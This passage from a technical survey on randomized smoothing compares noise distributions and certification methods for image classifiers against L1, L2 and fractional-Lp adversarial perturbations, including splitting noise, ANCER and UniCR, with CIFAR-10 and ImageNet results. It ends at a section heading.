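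Removing the noise before classification might also improve L1 results. In denoised smoothing, a separate model cleans each noisy copy and passes the result to an ordinary classifier. The two models together count as the base classifier, so the usual certificate applies. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) describes diffusion models, which many image generators use, as highly effective for denoising, and uses them for its own base classifiers.

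Recent work on denoised smoothing has concentrated on Gaussian noise. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) found that the diffusion model misestimates the noise, so the cleaned images differ systematically from those the classifier was trained on. The paper reports state-of-the-art L2 results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet after training the classifier to withstand this difference. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) uses information from the input to guide each denoising step, and treats the process as a long sequence of differentially private Gaussian mechanisms. *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (2025) aims to avoid the computation that diffusion-based certification requires by training a model directly on the relation between noisy and clean images.

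A Gaussian certificate covers L1 attacks up to the same radius as L2 attacks, so these methods also provide L1 guarantees, but the radius is smaller than uniform noise gives when ρ is moderate. The L1 theorem would also allow a denoiser for uniform noise, but it would probably need its own training because standard diffusion models learn to remove Gaussian noise. The classifiers that Yang and colleagues tested also did best on the noise they were trained on.

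## Splitting noise and exact L1 certificates

In 2021 Levine and Feizi replaced additive noise with splitting noise and certified more images against L1 attacks than uniform noise had, on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Splitting noise cuts the range of each colour value at a random point, and the network receives only the midpoint of the piece that contains the value. For a given vote, the certified radius is the same as with uniform noise. But the cuts in different pixels need not be independent, so a program can go through every possible case and count the votes exactly.

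### A random cut in each colour value

The method requires inputs with a known range, here 0 to 1. For each coordinate i, it draws a split point sᵢ uniformly between 0 and 2λ. If sᵢ is below 1, the split point divides the range into two pieces, and the network receives the midpoint of the piece that contains xᵢ. If sᵢ is 1 or more, the range is not split, and the network receives its midpoint, 1/2, regardless of the value of xᵢ.

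With λ = 1, a colour value of 0.3 might give:

| Split point | Piece that contains 0.3 | Value the network receives | What this implies about the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 to 1 | 0.6 | Above 0.2 |
| 0.8 | 0 to 0.8 | 0.4 | At most 0.8 |
| 1.5 | 0 to 1 | 0.5 | Nothing |

The original values 0.3 and 0.9 produce the same output for the split points 0.2 and 1.5 but different outputs for 0.8, because only 0.8 lies between the two values.

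The certificate follows from this observation. Take an image x and a perturbed image x + δ. Coordinate i gives different outputs for the two images only if its split point lands between xᵢ and xᵢ + δᵢ, which has probability |δᵢ|/(2λ). The probability that this happens in at least one coordinate is at most the sum of the separate probabilities:

P(the network receives different inputs) ≤ Σ|δᵢ|/(2λ) = ‖δ‖₁/(2λ).

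In all other cases the network receives exactly the same input for both images and returns the same scores. Since a score lies between 0 and 1, its average over the noise changes by at most ‖δ‖₁/(2λ). Uniform noise has the same Lipschitz bound, so the certified radius is again

R = λ(p₁ − p₂),

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of the winner and the runner-up.

The proof adds up probabilities, so it holds however the split points are related. Suppose that λ = 1 and an attacker changes one colour value by 0.4 and another by 0.2. The chances that a split point lands between the old and new values are 0.2 and 0.1. If the split points are independent, at least one does so with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28. Other ways of coupling the two points give probabilities from 0.2 up to the sum, 0.3.

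When λ is below 1/2, one cut per coordinate is not enough, so Levine and Feizi cut the range repeatedly at intervals of 2λ. The probability that a cut falls between two values that differ by |δᵢ| is still |δᵢ|/(2λ) when |δᵢ| ≤ 2λ. For larger differences, |δᵢ|/(2λ) exceeds 1, so it is trivially an upper bound on the probability.

### Counting every case

The colour values of an ordinary 8-bit image are multiples of 1/255. Levine and Feizi round 2λ down to a multiple of 1/255 and place the split points halfway between colour levels, which leaves 2λ·255 possible positions for each split point. If an attacker changes a value by k levels, k of these positions lie between the old and new values, so the probability of a split there is still |δᵢ|/(2λ).

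With independent split points there would be (2λ·255)^d combinations to check, far too many for any image. The deterministic version uses the freedom to couple them:

1. Before training, choose a fixed vector v with one pseudorandom entry for each coordinate, and store it with the classifier.
2. For each possible value of a single offset s, set every split point to sᵢ = (s + vᵢ) mod 2λ.
3. Run the network once for each of the 2λ·255 offsets and count the votes.

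Every sᵢ takes each of its positions exactly once, so it is uniformly distributed, as the proof requires. At σ = 3.5, 2λ is 12.12 and there are 3,091 cases. This number does not depend on image size, so an ImageNet image needs no more runs than a CIFAR-10 image.

The certificate also follows directly from the vote count. Changing one colour value by one level alters the network's input in exactly one of the cases. The winner can lose that vote and the runner-up can gain it, so the lead shrinks by at most two. If the winner leads by n votes, an attacker has to change the image by at least n/2 levels in total, which is an L1 distance of n/510.

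Suppose 1,500 of the 3,091 cases vote for "cat", 700 vote for "dog", and every other class gets fewer votes. The lead is 800, so the certified radius is 800/510 ≈ 1.57. The standard sampling procedure, which sets p₂ = 1 − ρ, would certify nothing here, because "cat" has less than half the votes.

On one NVIDIA 2080 Ti graphics card, the deterministic method certified a CIFAR-10 image at σ = 3.5 in 0.41 seconds on average, compared with 13.44 seconds for uniform noise with 100,000 samples. This speedup of about 33 times is close to the ratio of the numbers of runs. At σ = 0.5 there are only 441 cases, so the method is even faster.

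The deterministic classifier is faster to certify than a sampled one, but slower when only a prediction is needed. A sampled classifier can predict from a hundred noisy copies, while the deterministic one must run all its cases to find out which class wins. However, the deterministic guarantee applies to the exact classifier in use, which never abstains, even under attack.

### Why the offsets have to differ

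The simplest coupling would set v to zero and use the same split point everywhere. The proof still holds, but the classifier becomes almost useless at high noise. Whenever the common split point is above 1, the network receives a uniform grey image, so its vote is the same for every photograph. At σ = 3.5 this happens in 92% of cases. A label with more than 58% of the vote must then have received all the votes from grey images, so no change to the photograph can alter the prediction, and the true radius is unlimited even though the certified radius is finite.

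With varied offsets, every case keeps about 250 informative values in a CIFAR-10 image, as many as uniform noise does. The exact choice of v matters little. When Levine and Feizi trained and tested CIFAR-10 networks with three different random seeds, the best certified accuracies at each radius differed by at most 0.65 percentage points.

### Why additive noise cannot share its randomness

Derandomizing uniform noise in the same way, by deriving all the noise values from one random number, can fail, as Levine and Feizi show with a two-pixel example. With λ = 1/2, both pixels receive the same random number, uniform between −0.5 and 0.5. The base classifier returns 1 if the first noisy value exceeds the second by more than 0.4, and 0 otherwise.

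The two images are (0.8, 0.2) and (0.6, 0.4), at an L1 distance of 0.4. The classifier subtracts the second value from the first, which cancels the shared noise, so the difference is always 0.6 for the first image and 0.2 for the second. The classifier's average output falls from 1 to 0, although the uniform certificate would limit the change to 0.4.

Splitting noise with a shared split point hides most of this difference:

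| Split point | Pieces for (0.8, 0.2) | Pieces for (0.6, 0.4) | Network input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | Upper, upper | Upper, upper | Same |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | Upper, lower | Upper, upper | Different |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | Upper, lower | Upper, lower | Same |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | Upper, lower | Lower, lower | Different |
| 0.8 to 1 | Lower, lower | Lower, lower | Same |

The inputs differ for 40% of the split points, so no base classifier can change its average by more than 0.4.

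At λ = 1/2, the two kinds of noise have the same distribution in each pixel, up to scale. Levine and Feizi prove that their joint distributions also match only when all the coordinates are independent.

### Rounding errors

A sampled certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong, which an exact count avoids. Sampling with additive noise has another weakness. Computers round the sum of an image and its noise, so the result does not have exactly the distribution that the theorem assumes. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Voracek and Hein, 2023) shows how to exploit this rounding to obtain false certificates on CIFAR-10. *Certified Adversarial Robustness With Domain Constraints* (2025), a doctoral thesis, concludes that the standard implementation does not provide its guarantee.

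The problem seems easy to fix. For inputs with discrete levels, Voracek and Hein propose a sound procedure that runs at essentially the same speed and needs only fair coin flips. On the classifiers they tested, its certificates were very similar to the unsound ones, so the accuracies measured with ordinary sampling are probably about right, even though the proofs behind them are incomplete.

Splitting noise avoids the problem because, if no split point separates two images, the network receives the same input for both, bit for bit. Rounding inside the network then affects both in the same way, provided the hardware is deterministic.

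### Accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Levine and Feizi followed the experiments of Yang and colleagues as closely as they could, with the same architectures, training schedules and noise levels. They also retrained the uniform-noise networks and reproduced the published CIFAR-10 accuracies to within 1.5 percentage points. On all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, the best certified accuracies at each radius were:

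| L1 radius | Uniform | Splitting | Uniform, stability training | Splitting, stability training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 70.5% | **72.3%** | 71.1% | 71.2% |
| 1.0 | 58.4% | **63.1%** | 60.4% | 61.0% |
| 1.5 | 50.7% | **56.2%** | 52.9% | 54.2% |
| 2.0 | 43.2% | **51.3%** | 47.1% | 49.4% |
| 2.5 | 33.2% | **46.8%** | 42.3% | 45.5% |
| 3.0 | 26.0% | **42.7%** | 38.6% | **42.7%** |
| 3.5 | 20.7% | 38.3% | 33.8% | **39.5%** |
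| 4.0 | 17.1% | 33.6% | 27.1% | **36.5%** |

Here "splitting" is the deterministic version. With ordinary training, its lead over uniform noise grows from under two points at a radius of 0.5 to more than 16 at a radius of 4. The figures at radius 4 come from networks trained at σ = 3.5, and the one trained with splitting noise was also more accurate on unaltered images, at 65.4% compared with 53.4% for uniform noise.

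Stability training raised certified accuracy at every radius with uniform noise. With splitting noise, it lowered certified accuracy at radii up to 2.5 and clearly raised it only at 3.5 and 4. Levine and Feizi leave the reason as an open question.

With the extra data that Yang and colleagues had used, uniform noise was slightly ahead of splitting noise at a radius of 0.5 and level with it at 1. Splitting noise, which used no extra data, was ahead from 1.5 upwards.

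On ImageNet, Levine and Feizi tested 500 images at noise levels of 0.5, 2.0 and 3.5 and published the results as curves. Splitting noise did better than uniform noise at all three levels, with and without stability training. At high noise, stability training seemed to lower ordinary accuracy with splitting noise.

Some later comparisons omit splitting noise. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* compares its CIFAR-10 results with Laplace and uniform noise, so its strongest sampled baseline at a radius of 3 is well below the 42.7% that splitting noise had reached five years earlier.

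### Where the improvement comes from

The radius formula is the same as for uniform noise, so the improvement must come from the votes or from how the method counts them. To separate the two, Levine and Feizi also tested splitting noise with independent split points and ordinary sampling.

| Noise level | Uniform and independent splitting, both sampled | Independent and deterministic splitting |
|---|---|---|
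| Very low (σ = 0.15) | Little difference | Little difference |
| Intermediate | Very similar | Deterministic better |
| High | Splitting much better | Smaller difference |

At intermediate noise levels, then, the gain comes from the deterministic version. Levine and Feizi attribute it to the removal of estimation error, but the error from finite sampling is small. With 100,000 samples and a true ρ of 0.75, the lower confidence limit is typically about 0.004 too low, which reduces the radius by less than 1% of λ. Knowing the runner-up's exact share could increase the radius much more, as in the example of the cat and the dog.

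The deterministic version also changes the noise. Its networks train and run on a few thousand fixed patterns of split points, and they may learn to handle these patterns better than independent ones. The comparison doesn't separate this effect from that of exact counting. On ImageNet the deterministic version gained less, particularly at high noise. That is a little surprising if exact counting is the main cause, because with 1,000 classes the votes that the winner loses can be spread over more classes.

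At high noise, most of the gain comes from how splitting noise presents colour values to the network. Under uniform noise at σ = 3.5, the uninformative values range from −5.06 to 6.06, and the network has to learn to ignore them all. Splitting noise replaces them with a single value, 1/2.

When λ is at least 1/2, a fixed rule converts one form into the other. If z is a colour value with uniform noise added, the corresponding split value is

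- (z + λ)/2 if z is below 1 − λ,
- 1/2 if z is between 1 − λ and λ,
- (z − λ + 1)/2 if z is above λ.

When the coordinates are independent, applying this rule to every noisy value gives exactly the distribution of splitting noise. A developer could therefore get this part of the gain while keeping additive noise and its certificate, by applying the rule to the noisy input before it reaches the network. The rule raises ρ but doesn't change the radius at a given ρ, so the gain is consistent with the result that cubes are the best shape for additive noise against L1 attacks.

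It also supports the idea that convolutional networks do well under uniform noise because the noise's sharp edges reveal something about the original values. The rule keeps only this information and makes classification more accurate, so the networks were evidently not extracting all of it themselves. Levine and Feizi tried to help the networks extract it by placing a trained denoiser before the classifier. They trained the denoiser in three ways, and each time independent splitting noise still did better than uniform noise from σ = 2.0 upwards.

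### Certificates that use the pixel range

Splitting noise needs the limits of the pixel range to define its cuts, but its proof does not use them to restrict the attacker. Voracek and Hein's formulae for valid images do restrict the attacker to this range, and they require no change to the classifier or the noise.

Under independent uniform noise, the worst attack within the pixel range changes as many coordinates as possible by the full 1 and puts the remainder into one more. At σ = 3.5 this gives the following radii:

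| ρ | Any attack | Attacks that stay within the pixel range |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.21 | 1.23 |
| 0.75 | 3.03 | 3.35 |
| 0.9 | 4.85 | 5.94 |
| 1 | 6.06 | 8.05 |

The gain is greatest for confident votes, because a large budget must be divided among more coordinates. With a unanimous vote, the radius grows by a third, to close to 8.40, which is the radius against a change spread thinly over very many pixels. Independent splitting noise gives the same radii, because the probability that at least one split point falls in a gap equals the share of the cube that the same attack removes under uniform noise.

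The deterministic version does not share this gain. With independent split points, a single draw can separate several of the changed pixels at once, which reduces the total loss. With a shared offset, an attacker who knows v can choose pixels so that no draw separates more than one. Changing a black pixel value to white alters 255 of the 3,091 cases, and four well-chosen values alter 4 × 255 = 1,020 different cases, or 33%. Independent split points would limit the loss to 29%. Exact counting therefore gives a weaker certificate for very confident votes, where the restriction to valid images would help most.

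### Attacks measured with p below 1

*Provable Adversarial Robustness for Fractional Lp Threat Models* (Levine and Feizi, 2022) extends splitting noise to measures with p between 0 and 1. The Lp formula still works for these values, but the result is not a true norm because it violates the triangle inequality. Under these measures, a change spread over many values is larger than the same total change made to one value. With p = 1/2, changing one colour value by 0.25 has size 0.25, while changing 25 values by 0.01 each has size (25 × 0.1)² = 6.25. As p approaches 0, only the number of changed values matters. Levine and Feizi know of no practical attacks of this kind and offer the defence as a precaution.

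The proof needs the probability of separating two values to grow like |δᵢ|^p instead of |δᵢ|. For a fixed piece width w, the probability rises in a straight line to 1 at |δᵢ| = w and then stays flat. Averaging such curves over random widths produces a curve that bends downwards, and the right distribution of widths can match any smooth increasing curve of this kind that starts at 0 and does not exceed 1. To match |δᵢ|^p/α, the method chooses the width of the pieces for each coordinate as follows:

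- with probability (1 − p)/α, draw it from a density proportional to w^(p−1) on the range from 0 to 1;
- with probability p/α, set it to 1;
- otherwise, make no cut.

A direct calculation confirms this for p = 1/2 and α = 1. The random width is below |δᵢ| with probability ½·√|δᵢ|, and a cut then always separates the values. Larger widths contribute another ½·√|δᵢ|, so the total probability of separation is √|δᵢ|.

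By the same union bound, the class shares change by at most Σ|δᵢ|^p/α, so the certified radius is (α(p₁ − p₂)/2)^(1/p). With α = 18 and a unanimous vote, this radius is 9² = 81 for p = 1/2 and 9³ = 729 for p = 1/3. At a radius of 80 with p = 1/2, an attacker can set any eight colour values at will without changing the prediction.

The network needs both ends of each piece because the middle no longer determines them, so Levine and Feizi doubled the number of input channels. Exact counting is also harder because the widths have unequal probabilities. A mixed-integer linear program finds a distribution in which every probability is a multiple of 1/B and the separation curve never exceeds the target. With B = 1,000, the curve stays within 0.02 of the target. The experiments used 1,000α cases per image, up to 18,000.

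As a baseline, they converted the L1 certificates. No colour value can change by more than 1, so an L1 radius of R guarantees a radius of at least R^(1/p), or R itself if that is larger. The best certified accuracies on CIFAR-10 were:

| p | Radius | Converted L1 certificate | Random widths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 10 | 42.7% | 56.7% |
| 1/2 | 40 | 28.7% | 42.3% |
| 1/2 | 80 | 7.0% | 16.3% |
| 1/3 | 90 | 35.5% | 55.7% |
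| 1/3 | 360 | 24.8% | 44.1% |
| 1/3 | 720 | 6.1% | 20.8% |

The improvement is between 9 and 20 points. On ImageNet, one network certified many of the 500 test images to a radius near 80 with p = 1/2, while its ordinary accuracy stayed above 50%.

The construction does not extend beyond p = 1. A cut that separates black from white must separate two neighbouring levels between them, so the probability of separating black from white is at most the sum of the probabilities for the 255 steps. With p = 2 and α = 1, each step may be cut with probability at most 1/255², so black and white would be distinguishable with probability at most 1/255. Levine and Feizi leave exact certificates for L2 attacks at ImageNet scale as an open problem.

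## Noise fitted to the input or found by numerical search

An image classifier is rarely equally sensitive to every pixel. Changing the background may hardly matter, while a small change to an animal's face can alter the label. A developer can therefore add less noise to the sensitive pixels and more to the rest. This needs almost no new theory if the noise pattern is the same for every image, but choosing a different pattern for each image breaks the certificate's assumption that the noise distribution doesn't depend on the input.

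### A separate scale for each coordinate

Suppose that the noise in coordinate i is uniform between −λᵢ and λᵢ, so the noisy copies fill a box. Dividing each coordinate by its own λᵢ turns the box into a cube of half-side 1 and a perturbation δ into one with coordinates δᵢ/λᵢ. The certificate for the cube then gives the safe region directly:

Σ|δᵢ|/λᵢ ≤ 2ρ − 1.

The region is a stretched cross-polytope, which reaches furthest along the coordinates with the most noise. For Laplace noise with scales λᵢ, the same rescaling gives

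Σ|δᵢ|/λᵢ ≤ −ln(2(1 − ρ)).

*ANCER* (Eiras, Alfarra and colleagues, 2021) proves the uniform version by showing that the averaged scores have a slope of at most 1/(2λᵢ) along coordinate i. It also proves that Gaussian noise with unequal scales certifies an ellipsoid.

Take two coordinates and a base classifier with ρ = 0.9 under either of the following noises.

| | Equal scales | Unequal scales |
|---|---|---|
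| λ₁ and λ₂ | 1 and 1 | 0.75 and 3 |
| Safe change to the first coordinate alone | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Safe change to the second coordinate alone | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| Area of the safe region | 1.28 | 2.88 |
| Largest L1 ball inside it | 0.8 | 0.6 |

The unequal noise more than doubles the area but certifies a smaller L1 radius, because an attacker limited in L1 norm can put the entire perturbation on the first coordinate. In general, the size of the largest L1 ball inside the region depends only on the smallest scale.

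Eiras and colleagues compare regions of different shapes using a proxy radius, which is the right-hand side of the inequality multiplied by the geometric mean of the scales. It equals the ordinary radius when all the scales are equal, and is 1.2 for the unequal noise in the example. The proxy radius is proportional to the d-th root of the volume, so a large difference in volume can appear as a small difference in proxy radius. On CIFAR-10, a proxy radius 1% larger means a volume nearly 20 trillion times larger.

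### Fitting the scales to an image

The sensitive pixels differ between images, so ANCER searches for scales separately for each test image. It starts from the best single scale for that image, found with a method that Alfarra and colleagues introduced in 2020. It then takes 100 gradient steps, each with 100 noisy copies of the image, to increase both the proxy radius and the size of the largest ball inside the region. No scale may fall below the starting value. After the search, ANCER certifies the image in the usual way.

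For L1 attacks, Eiras and colleagues trained networks with uniform noise and stability training, then certified them in three ways:

| | CIFAR-10, same noise for all images | CIFAR-10, one scale per image | CIFAR-10, ANCER | ImageNet, same noise for all images | ImageNet, one scale per image | ImageNet, ANCER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified accuracy at 0.5 | 75% | 82% | 84% | 67% | 70% | 70% |
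| At 0.75 | 71% | 76% | 80% | 63% | 65% | 66% |
| At 1.0 | 46% | 58% | 63% | 0 | 46% | 48% |
| At 1.5 | 0 | 6% | 6% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average certified radius | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Average proxy radius | 0.78 | 0.95 | 1.10 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 1.51 |

Most of the gain in L1 radius comes from choosing one noise scale for each image. Using a separate scale for each pixel adds little more, especially on ImageNet, where it doubles the average proxy radius but leaves the average L1 radius almost unchanged. Per-pixel scales protect against more perturbations but help little against the worst one.

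The separate scales helped more with Gaussian noise and L2 attacks. For networks trained with Cohen and colleagues' method, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an L2 radius of 0.5 was 51% with the same noise for all images, 62% with one scale per image and 77% with ANCER.

The L1 comparison is informative only at small radii. Eiras and colleagues had limited computing power and used three noise levels, all weaker than the strongest that Yang and colleagues used. At a radius of 2, ANCER certified 2% of CIFAR-10 images, far fewer than Yang and colleagues certified simply by using larger cubes.

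The search takes less time than certification. In the L1 experiments, it raised the time per image from 7.4 to 11.5 seconds on CIFAR-10 and from 109.5 to 147 seconds on ImageNet.

### Why noise chosen for each image can break the guarantee

A smoothing certificate compares the votes at x and x + δ under the same noise distribution. If a method fits the noise to each input, it may use a different distribution at x + δ, and the certificate computed at x then no longer applies to the vote there.

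Fitting the noise to each input can go wrong. Suppose the base classifier takes a single number and returns "dog" between 0.4 and 0.6 and "cat" everywhere else. The system picks uniform noise with half-side 2 for the input 0, and half-side 0.1 for the input 0.5.

- At 0, "cat" gets 95% of the vote, so the certified radius is 1.8.
- At 0.5, every noisy copy lands between 0.4 and 0.6, so "dog" wins unanimously, with a certified radius of 0.1.

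Under the first certificate, the prediction at 0.5 should be "cat", but the system returns "dog". Each certificate is correct for a classifier that keeps its noise fixed, but neither applies to a system that switches between the two classifiers.

### Remembering earlier inputs

ANCER deals with this by adapting a memory procedure from Alfarra and colleagues. The system stores every input that it has certified, together with the label and the safe region. When a new input arrives, the system compares it with all the stored entries that have a different label:

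1. If the new input lies inside a stored region, the system abstains.
2. If the new region overlaps a stored one, the system shrinks the new region until they separate.
3. Otherwise, it keeps the new region unchanged.

A perturbed copy of a stored image then gets either the original label or no label.

For regions from uniform noise, the published shrinking step can leave the new region slightly too large. It replaces the new region with an L1 ball that reaches the point of the stored region nearest in Euclidean distance, but another point may be nearer in L1. For example, if the stored region is 2|z₁| + |z₂| ≤ 1 and the new input is (0.6, 0.6), the rule allows a radius of up to 0.48, although the true L1 distance to the region is 0.4. This doesn't affect the accuracies above, because Eiras and colleagues had the system abstain whenever two regions overlapped when they measured them.

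Because of the memory, storage and running time grow with the number of inputs, although a search tree might speed up the comparisons. The system also can no longer make quick predictions, because it must run the full certification procedure to check whether a label is consistent with the memory. Eiras and colleagues suggest using ANCER offline, where speed matters less.

The answers also depend on the order in which inputs arrive. If an attacker's altered image arrives first and gets a wrong label, the system stores that label, which may then take precedence over the result for the original image. Eiras and colleagues recommend resetting the memory whenever the model is updated, but this also removes the protection for earlier inputs.

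Test sets rarely produce conflicts between certified regions. Two CIFAR-10 images whose colour values differ by 0.1 on average are about 307 apart in L1, so regions with radii near 1 almost never meet. Eiras and colleagues found few overlaps and never had to abstain because an image lay inside another image's region. A deployed system would face many more conflicts if someone repeatedly submitted slightly altered copies of one image.

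### A network that generates the noise

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Anisotropic Randomized Smoothing* replaces the search with a small convolutional network, which takes the image as input and outputs the mean and spread of the Gaussian noise to add to each colour value. This noise generator trains together with the classifier on three losses. One rewards correct labels on noisy images, one keeps the smallest spread near a chosen target, and one keeps the means small.

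The reported gains are large, though only for L2 attacks. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy at a radius of 1 was 55%, compared with 22% for Cohen and colleagues and 32% for Alfarra and colleagues. On ImageNet at a radius of 2, it was 39%, compared with 19% and 31% respectively. The generator added about a third of a second to the 27 seconds needed to certify an ImageNet image.

Only the smallest spread enters the L2 radius, so at a given target the improvement has to come from a higher ρ. The paper suggests that the means help by moving an image towards the centre of its class. But the generator computes those means from the image, so an attacker who changes the image changes them too. In the extreme case, the generator could itself classify the image and encode its answer in the means as an easily read pattern. The base classifier would then have a ρ near 1 and a large certified radius, but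 a tiny change to the image that fooled the generator would flip the label.

The penalty on large means makes this less likely but does not rule it out. The certification procedure computes a radius for the generated noise and has no memory or other step to handle changes in that noise. The radii are therefore valid when the noise generated for the original image is kept fixed, but they do not show that the complete system resists attacks of that size.

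### Scales fixed in advance

The problem disappears if the scales don't depend on the image's content. *Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification* (Schuchardt, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2022) applies such noise to segmentation, where a model labels every pixel. A pixel's label depends mostly on its surroundings, so the method divides the image into a grid and smooths the labels in each cell with weak noise near that cell and stronger noise further away. The noise pattern depends on which cell is being labelled, which an attacker cannot change.

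Each label then has its own weighted limit on the perturbation, with high weights close to the label's pixel and low weights far from it. An attacker must choose one perturbation of limited total size for the whole image, and concentrating it in one corner has little effect on the labels in another. Schuchardt and colleagues use a linear program to find the maximum number of labels that a single perturbation could change. In one experiment on the Pascal-VOC benchmark with L2 attacks, the separate certificates covered no perturbation beyond a radius of 0.45, while the linear program certified some labels up to 1.15.

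The method needs more noisy images than ordinary smoothing because each of the 15 grid cells requires its own set. With equal numbers of samples per label, it gave better combinations of accuracy and robustness than ordinary smoothing for the more accurate models. Most of that advantage disappeared when ordinary smoothing could use the same total number of images.

### Estimating a radius numerically

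Fitting noise more freely requires a certificate for whatever density the search proposes. Hong, Wang and Hong (2022), in *UniCR*, built a program that estimates a radius for any continuous noise density q and any Lp norm, without a separate derivation for each. It works with an estimated lower limit on ρ, as other methods do, and a trial perturbation δ:

1. Draw noise vectors z and compute the likelihood ratio q(z − δ)/q(z) for each. Find the threshold t that the ratio stays below with probability ρ.
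2. Estimate the probability that the ratio stays below t after the shift. By the Neyman–Pearson rule, this is the smallest share that the winner could have left.
3. Lengthen or shorten δ by binary search until this share is one half.
4. Try other directions, and report the shortest such δ in the chosen norm.

The fourth step uses particle swarm optimization, which moves many trial directions towards the best ones found so far. For L1 and other finite norms, the swarm starts from perturbations that change one coordinate. For L∞, it starts from perturbations that change all coordinates equally. The whole calculation took less than ten seconds per image.

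The result is an approximation, not a proof, because a swarm can miss the worst direction among thousands of coordinates. When it does, the reported radius is too large, which is an unsafe error. Apart from sampling error, UniCR's radius is an upper limit on the radius provable from ρ.

The paper's confidence bound assumes that the search has found the optimum, as stated in an appendix. The bound also allows an error of 0.1 in each estimated probability, so the top class's true probability could be 0.4 when the estimate is 0.5. The algorithm as printed does not subtract a margin for this error.

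Hong and colleagues checked the estimates against exact formulas for Gaussian and Laplace noise, and the curves nearly coincided. This is encouraging, but the check is a weaker test of the search for Laplace noise and L1 attacks, because the worst direction there is a single coordinate, where the swarm already starts. They also attacked CIFAR-10 images with perturbations scaled to the estimated radius, and no attack succeeded, though a stronger one still might.

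They also propose using UniCR to test whether a published radius is tight. For Pareto noise, they estimated a larger radius than Yang and colleagues had proven, and concluded that the proven radius was too conservative. That may be true, but the estimate could also be larger because the search missed the worst direction. The test is more reliable for showing that a claimed radius is too large. If UniCR finds a δ shorter than the claimed radius, and sampling error cannot explain it, the claim is wrong.

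### Searching for a better distribution

Hong and colleagues used their estimates to search the family of densities proportional to exp(−|x/α|^β), which includes the Laplace (β = 1) and the Gaussian (β = 2). For each β, they trained a fully connected network on MNIST handwritten digits and certified 1,000 images. They scored each β by the area under the upper envelope of its certified accuracy curves at four noise levels up to σ = 1.

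| β | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.25 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score against L1 attacks | 2.61 | **2.84** | 2.74 | 2.43 | 2.26 | 2.22 | 1.89 |
| Score against L2 attacks | 0.00 | 1.04 | 1.60 | 2.09 | 2.20 | **2.21** | 1.73 |

They concluded that neither Laplace noise for L1 attacks nor Gaussian noise for L2 attacks is optimal. The L2 evidence is very weak, because the two best scores differ by less than half a percent and the table has no error bars.

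The L1 ranking holds on this test, but the test favours heavy-tailed noise. MNIST is so easy that ρ is nearly always high, and at high ρ Laplace noise certifies a larger radius than Gaussian noise. Each certificate used 1,000 noisy copies. If all of them get the same label, the largest certifiable radius at the usual confidence level is 3.03σ for Laplace noise and 2.46σ for Gaussian noise, a ratio of 1.23. The ratio of their scores is 1.21, so the table mostly reflects the radii that can be certified when all copies get the same label. The search also stopped at β = 5, so it did not test the uniform distribution (the limit for large β), which had done best on harder images.

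A second search, I-OPT, adjusts α and β for each image without changing the network, and keeps a change if the estimated radius grows. Starting from Laplace noise, it raised certified L1 accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 39% to 46% at a radius of 0.5 and from 17% to 22% at a radius of 1. Yang and colleagues had certified much higher accuracy with ordinary Laplace noise, though with a different network and 25 times as many noisy copies. On ImageNet, with a network trained on Gaussian noise, I-OPT raised the average L1 radius from 0.95 to 0.98, but the average fell from 2.44 to 2.36 for the 20% of images with the largest radii.

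I-OPT also gives each image its own noise, and its published algorithm doesn't check what noise a perturbed copy would receive. Even with an exact radius instead of an estimate, it would need a memory like ANCER's to guarantee its figures.

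## Noise for L2 and L∞ attacks and the limit set by dimension

Other noise distributions have matched Gaussian noise against L2 attacks, but none has clearly beaten it. Gaussian noise is also hard to beat against L∞ attacks, but its certified radius shrinks as the number of pixels grows. Several impossibility theorems show that this shrinkage is hard to avoid when a certificate uses only ρ.

### Spherical noise against L2 attacks

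The Wulff crystal for L2 attacks is a sphere, so Yang and colleagues tested three other kinds of noise with spherical level sets on CIFAR-10: uniform noise in a ball, an exponential family and a power-law family. All three did about as well as Gaussian noise, and none did better.

The radius for uniform noise in a ball depends on the overlap between two balls, much as it does for cubes. In high dimensions, each coordinate of a random point in the ball is nearly Gaussian, which gives

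R ≈ 2σ·Φ⁻¹(ρ/2 + 1/4),

where Φ is the standard Gaussian distribution function. For σ = 1, the L2 radii are:

| ρ | Gaussian | Uniform in a ball |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| 0.9 | 1.28 | 1.05 |
| 0.99 | 2.33 | 1.32 |
| 0.99993 | 3.8 | 1.35 |

The two noises are equally good when the vote is close, but the ball, like the cube, has a maximum radius, here 1.35σ.

*Effects of Exponential Gaussian Distribution on (Double Sampling) Randomized Smoothing* studies the densities between these two. They are proportional to exp(−‖z‖₂^η/(2s^η)), with the scale s chosen to keep σ fixed. The exponent η = 2 gives the Gaussian, η = 1 gives a density with a sharp central peak, and very large exponents approach the uniform ball. For d much larger than η, the paper derives the approximation

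ρ = Ψ(1/2 + R/(2σ√d)),

where Ψ is the distribution function of a Beta distribution with both parameters equal to (d − 1)/2. The exponent η has dropped out, and as d grows the formula approaches ρ = Φ(R/σ), the Gaussian certificate.

The exponent hardly matters because nearly all the noise lies close to a sphere of radius σ√d, as with the spherical noises compared earlier. The approximation fails only when η is comparable to d, as in the limit of the uniform ball.

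Measured accuracy also barely depended on η. With the same networks and η set to 1, 2, 4 or 8, certified accuracy at a radius of 1 was between 21.5% and 21.6% on CIFAR-10 and between 37.9% and 38.0% on ImageNet. At radii up to 3.5, accuracies for the four exponents never differed by more than 0.7 percentage points. The paper therefore adds many noise distributions that perform about as well as the Gaussian, but none that performs better.

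### Why Gaussian noise loses a factor of √d against L∞ attacks

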